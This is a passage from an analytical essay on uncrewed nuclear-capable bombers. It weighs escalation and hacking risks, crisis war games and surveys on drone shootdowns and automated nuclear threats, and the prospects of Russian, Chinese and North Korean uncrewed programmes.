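There is a similar dispute over cruise missiles. Indiana Public Media's *Nuclear Risks*, a commentary drawing on warnings by the former defence secretary William Perry, warns that a missile with nuclear and conventional versions could lead an enemy under attack to assume it is nuclear and overreact. War on the Rocks' *A Necessary Weapon* defends the planned American nuclear cruise missile on the grounds that Russia and China are developing their own, and that it is hard to see why the American one would be more destabilising. That is a fair reply to critics who single out the United States, but it does not address the difficulty of telling nuclear and conventional versions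 apart.

The present preference for crews on nuclear missions might slightly reduce the ambiguity about whether a B-21 is carrying nuclear weapons. If the United States promised never to put nuclear weapons on an uncrewed aircraft, and other states believed it, they could treat any uncrewed B-21 as conventional. The promise would be hard to verify, but the United States could not make it if it allowed uncrewed nuclear patrols. Other states could then mistake any uncrewed B-21 on a conventional raid for a nuclear bomber.

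A bomber's owner could also misread an attack on it. Avin and Amadae wrote about satellites and other systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An adversary might attack such a system believing it to be conventional, while its owner saw an attack on its nuclear forces. The same could happen if an adversary shot down a patrolling B-21 that it took for a conventional bomber. Crewed bombers also carry this risk, but longer uncrewed patrols would create more opportunities for it.

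### Leaders with no crew to lose

Bronk asked whether shooting down a drone in a tense encounter would be slightly less escalatory, since nobody would die, but also more likely. He left the question open. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That is only one case, and the drone was unarmed. If a downed aircraft carried nuclear weapons, its owner would urgently want them back, and the absence of a crew might do little to reduce tensions.

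Critics also fear that leaders would be more willing to fight if they had no crew to lose. Cornett raised this objection to his own proposal and dismissed it, because ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles already fly without crews. His answer is convincing when applied to the decision to use nuclear weapons, because a president who might lose whole cities in retaliation would not be swayed by the danger to two pilots.

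This argument is less convincing for earlier decisions. Leaders can use bombers, unlike missiles, to probe a border or threaten a rival without attacking. The risk that airmen will be killed or captured is one reason to be careful with such flights, and an uncrewed bomber would remove that risk. Leaders would still worry about losing a very expensive aircraft and its nuclear weapons, so the temptation to order risky flights is probably greater with cheap conventional drones. Researchers have used experiments and war games to try to measure the effect of removing the crew.

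### How the argument has shifted

Lowther and Cornett treated the uncrewed bomber mainly as a question about aircraft, asking what it would cost, whether it could get through air defences and how it would fit into the triad. Velez-Green and his co-authors turned to custody and hacking. Some later work focuses more on the networks that connect aircraft to their commanders than on individual aircraft, but a few publications are weak evidence of a general change in thinking.

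The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) warns that all digital systems are open to attack, including warheads, delivery vehicles and the systems that detect incoming missiles. This weakens the case against uncrewed bombers in one way, because a two-person crew would not protect the rest of the nuclear force from hackers. But an uncrewed bomber would depend more on its network than a crewed one does.

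*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a 2026 paper, links three kinds of danger to network structure. Highly centralised command nodes are efficient, but they can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. Complex networks, and those that mix nuclear and conventional functions, make inadvertent escalation and accidental use more likely. The paper ranks attacks that exploit trust in data to degrade decision-making as the most dangerous.

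If a patrol of 13 uncrewed bombers took its orders from one ground station, that station would be a very attractive target. An enemy could cut off the whole patrol by disabling the station, without finding a single aircraft, and much of the benefit of keeping the bombers in the air would be lost. The Air Force could divide control among several stations, but that would make the network more complex.

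Doubts about an uncrewed bomber's data would be a problem even if nobody had broken into its systems. Commanders would rely entirely on the aircraft's own sensors and outside tracking. If they suspected that an intruder was falsifying its reports, they could not ask a pilot to check the instruments. They might recall the whole patrol during a crisis, or feel pressure to use the bombers before losing control of them. A crew's report would also travel by radio and could be false, but it would give commanders another source.

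Opinion has moved less on whether people should make the nuclear decision itself. Bronk thought existing automation was good enough for many combat missions, including attacks on air defences, noting that experimental American X-45 drones had worked together to find and attack simulated missile sites by 2005. But he saw strong arguments for keeping pilots on nuclear missions, because human understanding of a confusing situation had helped avert disaster before. Horowitz and colleagues judged in 2019 that machine learning was not mature enough for use in nuclear operations without human control. AI has improved greatly since then, which could help both the designers of such aircraft and the people trying to hack them.

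The best-known example of human judgement averting disaster is from 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles with its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds that the alert was real at about even and reported a malfunction to his superiors. He was right, and his decision is excellent evidence for keeping people involved in judging whether an attack is real. But Petrov was in a bunker, not in an aircraft, and an uncrewed bomber could also have people like him on the ground.

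## Experiments and war games on uncrewed aircraft and automated threats

Past incidents suggest that governments react less strongly to losing a drone than to losing a crew. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the following month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But two incidents cannot establish that Russia reacted more strongly because the jet had a crew, since a second shootdown so soon might have angered Moscow anyway. Researchers have therefore run experiments that vary only whether the aircraft has a crew.

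### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran a crisis war game with 28 participants who had military experience, randomly assigned to seven teams of three to five. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia used a surface-to-air missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

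All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams proposed measures such as a diplomatic protest, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. Two of the teams that lost a crew also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. The sample is tiny, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed version only one time in 35.

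The players' discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." But anger mattered less than preventing further attacks, protecting America's reputation and avoiding a wider war, which took up most of the talk. The drone teams worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected, but they thought they could show resolve without bombing anyone.

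The war games could not separate the effect of having a crew aboard from the effect of four deaths. To do so, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers, who chose a response on a five-step scale from no action to a limited airstrike. Some read that a drone had been lost, and others that a pilot had been killed, captured or rescued. The officers favoured stronger retaliation for the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

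Neither test varied the drone's value, which matters a great deal for a bomber. A Predator cost just over $4 million, and one player called it "a mostly disposable asset". Another officer said that if the United States had lost an extremely sensitive aircraft, it could send in special forces or carry out a strike, despite the high risk of escalation. An uncrewed B-21 carrying nuclear weapons would be extremely sensitive. The officer's remark is only one opinion, but it suggests that players might abandon the restraint they showed in these games if the wreckage contained hydrogen bombs.

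### More flights and shootdowns, less retaliation

Governments may send drones on more dangerous flights than crewed aircraft, so a weaker reaction to losses does not by itself make drones safer. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, a 2016 survey experiment, asked about three decisions in a territorial dispute. Half the respondents read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. The table gives the approval rates among 259 members of the American public.

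| Decision | Approval, drone | Approval, crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Send aircraft that have a 50% chance of being shot down | 52% | about 42% |
| Shoot down the other side's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| After losing an aircraft, shoot down the next enemy one, crewed or not | 23% | 64% |

CNAS's commentary says the gap over shooting down aircraft is much smaller than the gap over sending them, but in its own figures the shooting-down gap is larger. The overall pattern also appeared among 656 people with an interest in defence, almost half of whom had served in the military. A separate war game by Lin-Greenberg also suggested that players would attack a rival's drones more readily if they expected no retaliation.

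A rough calculation can combine these tendencies by treating the approval rates as the probabilities that governments would take each step. On that assumption, a dispute would lead to a drone being sent and shot down 37 per cent of the time (0.52 × 0.72), compared with 19 per cent for a crewed aircraft. Retaliation would follow in about 9 per cent of disputes with drones and 12 per cent with crewed aircraft, a difference that about 40 per cent more drone flights would cancel out. Survey answers are not real probabilities, but the calculation shows why a study of retaliation alone cannot settle whether uncrewed patrols are safer.

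Respondents in these experiments always knew whether the aircraft had a crew, but an adversary watching an optionally crewed B-21 on radar would not. It might fire because it believed the bomber was empty, and kill two people. Respondents to the American survey were more willing to shoot at drones and more willing to retaliate when a crew was killed, and this mistake would combine the two effects. By the same rough method, a crewed bomber mistaken for an empty one would lead to retaliation 46 per cent of the time (0.72 × 0.64), compared with 29 per cent if the adversary knew that a crew was aboard.

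The findings may also depend on the country. CNAS put the same questions to 263 people in India, who were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. But whether an aircraft had a crew made no statistically significant difference to their support for shooting it down or for retaliating. They were much more willing than Americans to retaliate for a lost drone, and CNAS suggests this may be because the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir has made them more used to clashes. Neither public sample was representative, so this evidence is weak. But if CNAS's explanation is right, restraint over lost drones may be least reliable between nuclear-armed neighbours that often fight.

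The CNAS respondents with military service were also more likely than others to support retaliation for a lost drone. This seems to conflict with the restraint of Lin-Greenberg's players, although his teams could choose from a wide range of responses and CNAS offered only one. Lin-Greenberg has since developed his argument in a book. He writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, meaning that states can clash over them without moving directly to deadly fighting.

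### Whether a threat without a crew is believable

The political scientist Amy Zegart has challenged the idea that a threat has to be costly to be credible. Zegart (2014) argued that drones might make cheap signals more effective than costly ones such as sending ground troops. She later surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed, and that drones could show resolve in new ways. According to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she saw three advantages in drones: a state can keep using them through a long conflict, punish an opponent with precision and near certainty, and change the relative costs of the war for the two sides.

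Only part of this argument applies to a nuclear bomber. A conventional drone can carry out small strikes week after week, so its owner can demonstrate that the threat is real. Nobody can demonstrate a nuclear threat this way without starting a nuclear war, and a hydrogen bomb cannot punish precisely. The point about endurance does apply, because a government could keep uncrewed bombers near a crisis for longer than crewed ones. The officers' answers are evidence that military professionals do not dismiss a threat just because it puts no crew at risk. But the officers were judging drones in general, and their opinions in a survey may differ from a government's reaction in a crisis.

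*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory RAND report on conventional conflict, drew on a war game with AI and autonomous systems. It concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. These findings could both be true if an ally cares mainly that American forces are present, while an adversary also considers whether attacking them would kill Americans. That explanation is speculative, and a single game is weak evidence for either finding.

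The players in RAND's game also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment, which suggests that handing some control to a machine can itself be a threat. But the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

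Other war games have tested how people behave when they find a weakness in an enemy's nuclear command system. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) summarises a series by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, who recruited officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many teams that could exploit such a weakness did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of groups with a way into the enemy's system launched a nuclear attack. The summary gives no rate for groups without one, so it is unclear whether the weakness caused the attacks. Still, the results weaken the assumption that a rival would consider it too risky to interfere with a vulnerable control network.

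### An automated nuclear threat over Estonia

The most direct experimental evidence on nuclear threats and automation concerns the decision to launch. It comes from *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), whose co-author Michael Horowitz had also co-written the 2019 analysis that warned against uncrewed nuclear bombers. In the experiment, members of the British public and Parliament were asked to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European members of NATO if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

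In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed his order, and in the automated version the system is switched on. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line and said how strongly they supported crossing it.

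Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on three groups. The first was 800 members of the public in September 2023, half of whom read each version. The second was about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024, who read milder wording that no longer stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The third was 117 MPs in October 2024, who read both versions of the milder wording in random order. The table shows the effect of automation on each group.

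| Group | Belief that Russia would launch | Support for crossing Putin's line | Fear of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | Up 12.3 points | Lower; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Up more than 13 points |
| Public, 2024 | Higher | No significant change | Higher |
| MPs, 2024 | No significant change | Down about 9 points | No significant change |

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later essay by Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), reports that the public's belief in the threat rose by over 13 points. It describes a survey of more than 1,000 people, so this figure may come from the 2024 group. By either figure, automation made the threat noticeably more believable to the public. Its effect on the public's willingness to back down is less certain, because it was significant in only one of the two surveys.

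The MPs showed nearly the opposite pattern. According to *Out of the Loop Again*, an earlier version of the journal article, they put the chance of a Russian launch at an average of 38.5 per cent under human control and 39.1 per cent under automation. But automation reduced their support for crossing the line by nine percentage points, a net shift of about ten of the 117 MPs. Their average support changed by only 0.18 on the full seven-point scale.

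Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public and have more faith in it, though they concede that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert. MPs may also have doubted that Putin would give up control. Leaders dislike handing important decisions to anyone, outsiders could hardly inspect the software, and a state that gained from such a threat would have a reason to bluff. MPs were told in the experiment that intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, but they could still have doubted it.

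The milder wording is a poor explanation, because the 2024 public group also read it and still found the automated threat more believable. The design may have contributed, since each MP answered the same questions about both versions and might have wanted to seem consistent. However, the MPs still changed their answers about crossing the line between versions.

It is harder to explain why MPs would back down from a threat that they did not find more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz think MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, because nobody can bargain with one. Greater uncertainty would matter to MPs who wanted above all to avoid the worst outcome, though it would not change a strict calculation of expected harm if the best estimate stayed at about 39 per cent. The other suggestion is that an unprecedented automated threat would give MPs a better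 excuse to offer voters for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

Making the threat explicit affected MPs more than automating it did. The MPs always read a vaguer warning from Putin, which did not mention nuclear weapons, before the two nuclear threats. Compared with that warning, the explicit threat under human control moved their answers on crossing the line by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, about twice the additional effect of automation. The reading order may have influenced this result, but it suggests that governments watching a nuclear patrol might pay more attention to what its owner had threatened than to whether a person or a machine controlled the aircraft.

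### Automating the decision and removing the crew

The Estonia experiment does not show that an uncrewed bomber would make a nuclear threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation strengthens a threat by taking away a leader's chance to back down. An uncrewed bomber on patrol still needs an order to attack, so a president can still back down. By their reasoning, removing the crew should add nothing to the threat.

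The exception would be a bomber programmed to attack if it lost contact with its commanders. If a government announced such a rule, an adversary that jammed the link could trigger an attack on itself. The threat would then closely resemble the one in the experiment, so the results would be relevant, including the public's greater fear of an accidental launch. Schwartz and Horowitz's essay contrasts automated nuclear launch with conventionally armed drones, which they consider much less dangerous, but an uncrewed nuclear bomber under a president's control is neither.

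The experiments with conventional aircraft are closer to the bomber case in one way, because they remove the crew but leave the decisions to people. They point to a trade-off. Lin-Greenberg found restraint after the loss of an uncrewed aircraft, but the expectation of that restraint could make sending one a weaker signal, as RAND's game suggests. The responses of Zegart's officers are evidence that the signal might survive, and Post's statistical work on past threats implies that signals sent with crewed aircraft had little credibility anyway. For a bomber, the trade-off depends on whether people would still show restraint after a loss if nuclear weapons were aboard.

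### How to test the question directly

A better experiment would vary the crew and the weapons separately while always leaving the launch decision to a human. Every participant would read that a bomber was patrolling near a rival's border during a crisis and could attack only on the president's order. The six versions of the scenario would combine either conventional or nuclear weapons with two people aboard, nobody aboard, or a crew status that the owner refused to disclose.

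Some participants would play the bomber's owner and decide whether to order the flight. Others would play the rival, estimate the chance that the owner would go to war, and choose whether to shoot. The owners would then learn that the rival had shot the bomber down and that the wreckage lay in the rival's territory. They could negotiate for the weapons' return, send troops to recover them or bomb the crash site, among other responses. Asking the owners about recovery separately from revenge would show whether they were reacting to the missing weapons or to the deaths.

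A survey would need about 480 people reading each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a nine-point difference like the one among MPs. War games would reveal more of the participants' reasoning but would be harder to organise. Researchers would need about 40 teams for each version to detect a rise from 30 to 60 per cent in the share of teams ordering strikes. With four players to a team, each version would require 160 people, nearly six times as many as Lin-Greenberg recruited in total. Researchers could start with only the crewed and uncrewed versions of the nuclear patrol. If teams that lost an uncrewed bomber ordered strikes about as often as teams that lost a crew, the restraint seen with Predators would be a poor guide to nuclear patrols.

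## Why less secure nuclear states might choose uncrewed delivery, and what they are building

The United States can keep crews in its nuclear bombers with little loss of security because it has missile submarines at sea. A government that doubts whether any of its weapons would survive a first strike has more reason to take risks. Horowitz and colleagues generalized this idea, hypothesizing that the more a state fears for its second-strike capability, the more risk it will accept from automation in its nuclear forces.

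The reasoning starts from the "always-never dilemma". Leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when ordered and never go off otherwise, but measures that serve one aim often harm the other. A secure state can put more weight on preventing unintended use, while an insecure one worries more about whether its weapons will work when ordered.

A new fleet of uncrewed bombers adds more to a state's ability to retaliate after a first strike when its existing forces are less secure. Let p be the chance that the existing forces could retaliate, and q the chance that the bombers could. If the two are independent, the bombers raise the overall chance of retaliation by q × (1 − p). With q at 50 per cent, a state whose existing forces have a 95 per cent chance gains only 2.5 percentage points, while a state whose forces have a 20 per cent chance gains 40 points for the same risk of crashes and hacking.

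The hypothesis covers more than aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues expect a frightened government to consider automating its early warning, targeting or launch procedures, as well as putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms that can stay out for longer. They do not expect every such government to do all of these. The hypothesis is therefore hard to refute, because almost any new automation by a frightened government would support it.

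The best historical support for the hypothesis that less secure nuclear states might choose uncrewed delivery is Perimeter, the Soviet system for passing launch authority to officers in a bunker. The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about it, which suggests that its purpose was not to deter Washington. Former Soviet officers said that it was meant to calm their own leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation would follow an attack anyway. But the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, so the hypothesis depends on how vulnerable leaders feel, and they can feel vulnerable even with a large arsenal.

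### What an uncrewed aircraft might offer

Low price is the most obvious attraction. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) reports that Ukraine was building an average of 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and wanted to reach 1,000. No air force buys bombers in numbers close to these. But the saving matters less for nuclear weapons, because the warhead is the scarce part. A state with 50 warheads needs at most 50 one-way aircraft to carry them, and it would be odd to risk losing a warhead to save money on the aircraft. Cheap drones also carry light loads, while a simple nuclear warhead can weigh several hundred kilograms.

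A drone could also give range to a state that has no large bombers. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation*, a 2017 policy report co-written by Scharre, suggests that such states may have more to gain from nuclear drones than the United States does. Scharre told Discover that many nuclear-armed countries cannot build a long-range bomber that can get through modern air defences. A state with a few bombs could try converting its old jets instead of designing a new aircraft, much as the US Air Force planned to do with its B-47s. CNAS describes kits of sensors and controls that can make an existing aircraft fly by itself, and China has already turned retired J-6 fighters into drones.

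Aircraft that can stay aloft for long periods appeal most to states without secure submarines. But keeping them aloft requires tankers, spare engines and trained ground crews, and poorer states are short of all of these.

Some governments might also want uncrewed aircraft because they do not trust their pilots. North Korean pilots defected to South Korea in MiG fighters in 1953, 1983 and 1996. A pilot who defected with a nuclear bomb aboard would give the enemy the weapon and its secrets, and one who stayed might refuse an order or join a coup. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of its officers could automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people keep control.

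The same regimes often fear that an enemy will kill their leaders at the start of a war, before anyone can order retaliation. An aircraft already on patrol with standing instructions could still attack. North Korea's nuclear forces law of September 2022 reflects this fear, stating that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". It does not specify whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would follow orders given in advance, and it does not mention drones.

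### Why not use a missile?

Missiles can satisfy nearly all of these wishes. They have no pilots who might defect, they need no radio link after launch, and nuclear states already own them. They are also much faster than drones. A ballistic missile covers 1,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. A jet drone flying at 800 kilometres an hour takes an hour and a quarter, and a propeller drone at 200 kilometres an hour takes five hours.

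A missile on a truck can also survive a first strike if its crew can hide it. In the earlier arithmetic, mobile missiles with a 50 per cent chance of surviving would add the same 40 percentage points as the bombers, without keeping nuclear weapons in the air during peacetime. The hypothesis is therefore a good explanation of why an insecure state would take risks, but it doesn't explain well why that state would choose to keep nuclear-armed bombers in the air.

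Air defences make the comparison worse for cheap drones. Horowitz and colleagues accept that inexpensive systems are less likely to survive, and the war in Ukraine has since led several countries to build inexpensive weapons to stop them. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Company F-Drones Develops Low-Cost F-Jet 80 Interceptor to Counter Shaheds* (2026) describes a small jet designed to intercept Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Militarnyi's *China Begins Mass Production of New H-07 Interceptor Drone* (2026) reports that a Chinese company has begun mass-producing another interceptor. Both reports show that engineers now take the problem seriously, but neither gives a success rate, so it is unclear from them how well the interceptors work.

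The number of warheads a state would need depends heavily on how likely each drone or missile is to get through. If each drone has a one-in-five chance, a state has to send 11 nuclear-armed drones to be at least 90 per cent sure that one arrives (1 − 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.91). Two missiles are enough if each has a four-in-five chance. Sending 11 drones at one target would use more than a fifth of a 50-warhead arsenal.

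Decoys could reduce the number of nuclear warheads an attacker needs. If the defender can shoot down at most 240 drones in a night and the attacker sends 300, one in five gets through, and the attacker needs 11 nuclear warheads among them. If it sends 600, three in five get through, and it needs only three. Ukraine produces 600 drones in two days. However, the decoys would have to look like the nuclear drones on radar, and the nuclear drones would have to be bigger than most of those now in mass production. Using decoys this way would also lead the enemy to treat every large drone raid as a possible nuclear attack.

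Drones used in this way would not come back, so they would effectively be slow cruise missiles. An uncrewed bomber that waits and returns needs a reliable long-distance communications link. The United States has military communications satellites and allies who can host ground stations. A poorer state has far fewer of both, and a stronger enemy would attack the ones it had. If the hypothesis is right, the states most willing to use uncrewed bombers are among those least able to control them.

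Autocrats have a further reason to hesitate, because a leader who doubts his pilots would still have to trust the ground operators, the technicians who load the software and the guards who watch both groups. Any of them might help a coup without being in the aircraft. Warheads are also easier to watch over in a bunker than in the air. Leaders may distrust the machines too. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better, and lost faith in it more quickly than in a human when it made a mistake. If rulers react the same way, one crash could end a nuclear drone programme.

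The missile's one real disadvantage is that its launch looks like an attack. James Hasik and Rachel Rizzo write in their Atlantic Council article that an enemy would almost immediately detect even a single ballistic missile leaving an American silo, and might respond with nuclear weapons. A recallable aircraft could be more useful to a government that wanted to raise its readiness without appearing to attack. So a nuclear drone would make most sense for a state whose missile bases were exposed, whose enemy was close and better at stopping ballistic missiles than low-flying aircraft, and whose communications were good enough for recall. It is hard to name a state that meets all these conditions.

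### Russia

Russia is the only country whose commanders have publicly predicted an uncrewed strategic bomber for the middle of the century. In August 2012 Lieutenant General Anatoly Zhikharev, then head of its long-range aviation, said that a pilotless "sixth-generation" bomber might appear in "around 2040-2050", according to RIA Novosti's *Russia could deploy unmanned bomber after 2040*. It would follow the PAK DA, a stealth bomber under development at the Tupolev design bureau and then due to enter service in about 2025.

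His successor, Lieutenant General Sergey Kobylash, repeated the idea in December 2019, around the 105th anniversary of Russia's bomber force (Trimble, *Russia Reveals Unmanned Bomber Plan For 2040*). Kobylash said that by 2040 Russia would have a sixth-generation strategic bomber that would "already" be unmanned. C4ISRNET's *Will Russia's nuclear-armed bombers in 2040 be drones* (2020) called the plan aspirational and noted that he had not explicitly promised to put nuclear weapons under a robot's control. A strategic bomber would normally have a nuclear role, but Russia could do what American officials prefer and put crews aboard only for nuclear missions.

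These official statements carry some weight because the generals who made them were in charge of the bombers. But the aircraft they were discussing was more than twenty years away, so both would have retired long before anyone could check the prediction, and neither named a contract, a budget or a design.

The reports from 2016 are much weaker. That July, Lieutenant Colonel Aleksei Solodovnikov, of the academy that trains officers for Russia's missile forces, told RIA Novosti that the academy was working on a hypersonic bomber able to make nuclear strikes from space. Velez-Green's CNAS commentary cited unnamed officials, quoted by the news outlet Pravda, who said the bomber would have an unmanned variant, but he noted that nobody had confirmed this. SpaceDaily's *Russian MoD Denies Plans for Nuclear-Capable Outer Space Strategic Bomber* (2016) reported that the Russian Defence Ministry had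 denied the whole project a day after Solodovnikov described it, saying that military colleges had no competence to build such things. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Russia developing a hypersonic space bomber?* quoted a ministry representative as saying that space bombers at the academy were "out of the question".

The claim that the space bomber would have an unmanned variant may have come from confusion with a different aircraft. That summer Colonel General Viktor Bondarev, commander of Russia's Aerospace Forces, told reporters that a sixth-generation fighter would come in crewed and uncrewed versions. Interfax's *Sixth-generation fighter jet to exist in two versions* (2016) and TASS both carried his remarks, and neither mentioned a bomber. This explanation is a guess, but even without it, a story that the government denied within a day is poor evidence of a nuclear drone programme.

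Russia has struggled to build even the PAK DA, the bomber that comes before the uncrewed one. Interfax's *First PAK DA bomber flight due in 2019* (2015) quoted Bondarev as saying in February 2015 that work was proceeding without delay and the bomber would fly in 2019. In January 2020 Izvestia wrote that three prototypes would be ready for testing in April 2023 and production would start in 2027. In late 2021 Russian media expected a first flight around the end of 2024. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *B-21 już zrzuca bomby, a Moskwa i Pekin nadal nie zbudowały bombowca* (5 December 2026) found that Russia had met none of the deadlines and had still not shown a prototype, 17 years after signing the development contract.

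The PAK DA programme does appear to be active. In November 2025 the open-source intelligence group InformNapalm and a Ukrainian cyber centre published documents that hackers had taken from OKBM, a Russian maker of aircraft parts. They include work on the hydraulic mechanism for the bomber's bomb-bay doors. Western and Ukrainian commentators took the documents as proof that the bomber was short of money, behind schedule and dependent on foreign machine tools. Some critics also stressed that two components resembled those of the Su-57 fighter. A Chinese article, 澎湃新闻's *被遗忘的“幽灵斯基”* (2026), reasonably objected that two small parts are little evidence of Russia's ability to design a bomber. The leak does not settle whether the PAK DA will have an uncrewed configuration, which Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian military technology, told C4ISRNET in 2020 was "the real question". Neither account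 of the leak describes any equipment for flying the bomber without a crew.

Russia's existing bomber fleet has shrunk. Ukraine put the loss from the June 2025 drone raid at 12 bombers after analysts studied satellite photographs. 澎湃新闻 calculated that this was about a tenth of the bomber force, if Ukraine's estimate of some 120 aircraft was right. The loss gives Russia a reason to want replacements, but not necessarily uncrewed ones, since they are as easy to destroy on the ground as crewed bombers.

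The most relevant Russian hardware is the S-70 Okhotnik, a jet-powered combat drone shaped like a flying wing. It first flew on 3 August 2019, for just over 20 minutes at about 600 metres, according to The National Interest's *By 2040, NATO Will Face Russia’s Sixth-Generation, Unmanned Strategic Bomber* (2020). In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot one down over Ukrainian-held territory, apparently because its operators had lost control of it. The drone was carrying a conventional weapon, and Ukrainians collected the wreckage. The incident is a small version of the disaster that critics of uncrewed nuclear bombers describe. It involved one of Russia's most advanced drones, only a few years before the PAK DA's development was supposed to be nearing completion.

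Russia is nevertheless developing two uncrewed strategic weapons, the nuclear-armed torpedo Poseidon and the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik. They are good evidence that Moscow is willing to send nuclear warheads on very long journeys without a crew. Both make one-way attacks, so they are weaker evidence that it would let an uncrewed aircraft patrol with nuclear weapons and return with them.

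### China

China announced in 2016 that it would build a new long-range bomber, which outsiders call the H-20. According to Rzeczpospolita, it had still not shown the aircraft to the public by December 2026. Its current bomber force consists of about 150 H-6s, many of them fairly new, though the type descends from a 1950s Soviet design. Some can carry a large ballistic missile under the fuselage, and at a parade in Beijing in September 2025 the government presented an air-launched missile as part of its nuclear forces. All H-6s have crews and, as with the American B-52, only the missiles they launch are uncrewed.

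Chinese officials have not said that the H-20 will be able to fly without a crew. Some commentators assume that it must match the B-21 in this respect, but they are speculating, since nobody outside the programme has seen the aircraft.

Commercial satellite images from 2025 showed two very large flying-wing aircraft at Malan, a test base in China's western region of Xinjiang. Analysts put their wingspans at roughly 42 and 52 metres, the larger matching that of the B-2. Both seemed to be uncrewed. A video that circulated in October of that year probably showed the smaller one in flight. A third type, the GJ-11, is a much smaller combat drone that China has displayed since 2019.

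If the estimates are right, China is probably closer than any country except the United States to having an uncrewed aircraft as big as a strategic bomber. But the size of the two aircraft does not establish their purpose, and their long thin wings would suit a spy plane as well as a bomber on a long patrol. Outside analysts mostly took them for high-altitude reconnaissance drones, perhaps able to carry weapons, and no Chinese official has linked either to nuclear missions.

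China's nuclear policy gives it less reason to risk uncrewed delivery than it had twenty years ago. In *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration*, Kroenig and Rosenstein (2026) warn that the United States will soon have to deter two adversaries with arsenals as large as its own, and they consider China's the faster-growing of the two. China's new weapons are mainly missiles, based in silos, on trucks and in submarines. Beijing has evidently responded to fears about its arsenal's survival in the usual way, by building more launchers.

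China may fit the hypothesis better in nuclear command. Horowitz and colleagues describe Chinese officials as worried that their early-warning systems would miss a sudden American strike, whereas American officials worry more about false alarms. They link this fear to China's heavy investment in AI that would help commanders recognise an attack and respond. If they are right, insecurity has encouraged automation in China's command posts but not in its aircraft.

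### North Korea

In slides for a March 2020 talk to a US Strategic Command academic group, Horowitz described North Korea as a fairly new nuclear power with weak conventional forces, a repressive government and a fear of attacks on its leadership. He concluded that it should "in theory" have more interest in autonomy of all kinds, especially uncrewed nuclear vehicles. At the time, there was no hardware to support this prediction.

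Three years later, in March 2023, North Korean state media claimed that the country had tested such a vehicle. The Haeil is an underwater drone meant to explode near a port or a fleet and swamp it with a "radioactive tsunami". State media said it cruised for 59 hours before its test warhead went off. They reported further tests that April and in January 2024, and the army drove what looked like several Haeils through Pyongyang at a parade in July 2023.

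The parade is evidence only that the object exists. No outsider has seen one travel under its own power for days or knows whether a nuclear warhead fits inside. South Korea's military said at the time that North Korea's claims were probably exaggerated and possibly false. Even if they are true, the weapon is slow. In the April test it supposedly covered 1,000 kilometres in 71 hours, about 14 kilometres an hour. At that speed it would need a day and a half to reach the South Korean port of Busan, which a ballistic missile could hit in less than ten minutes.

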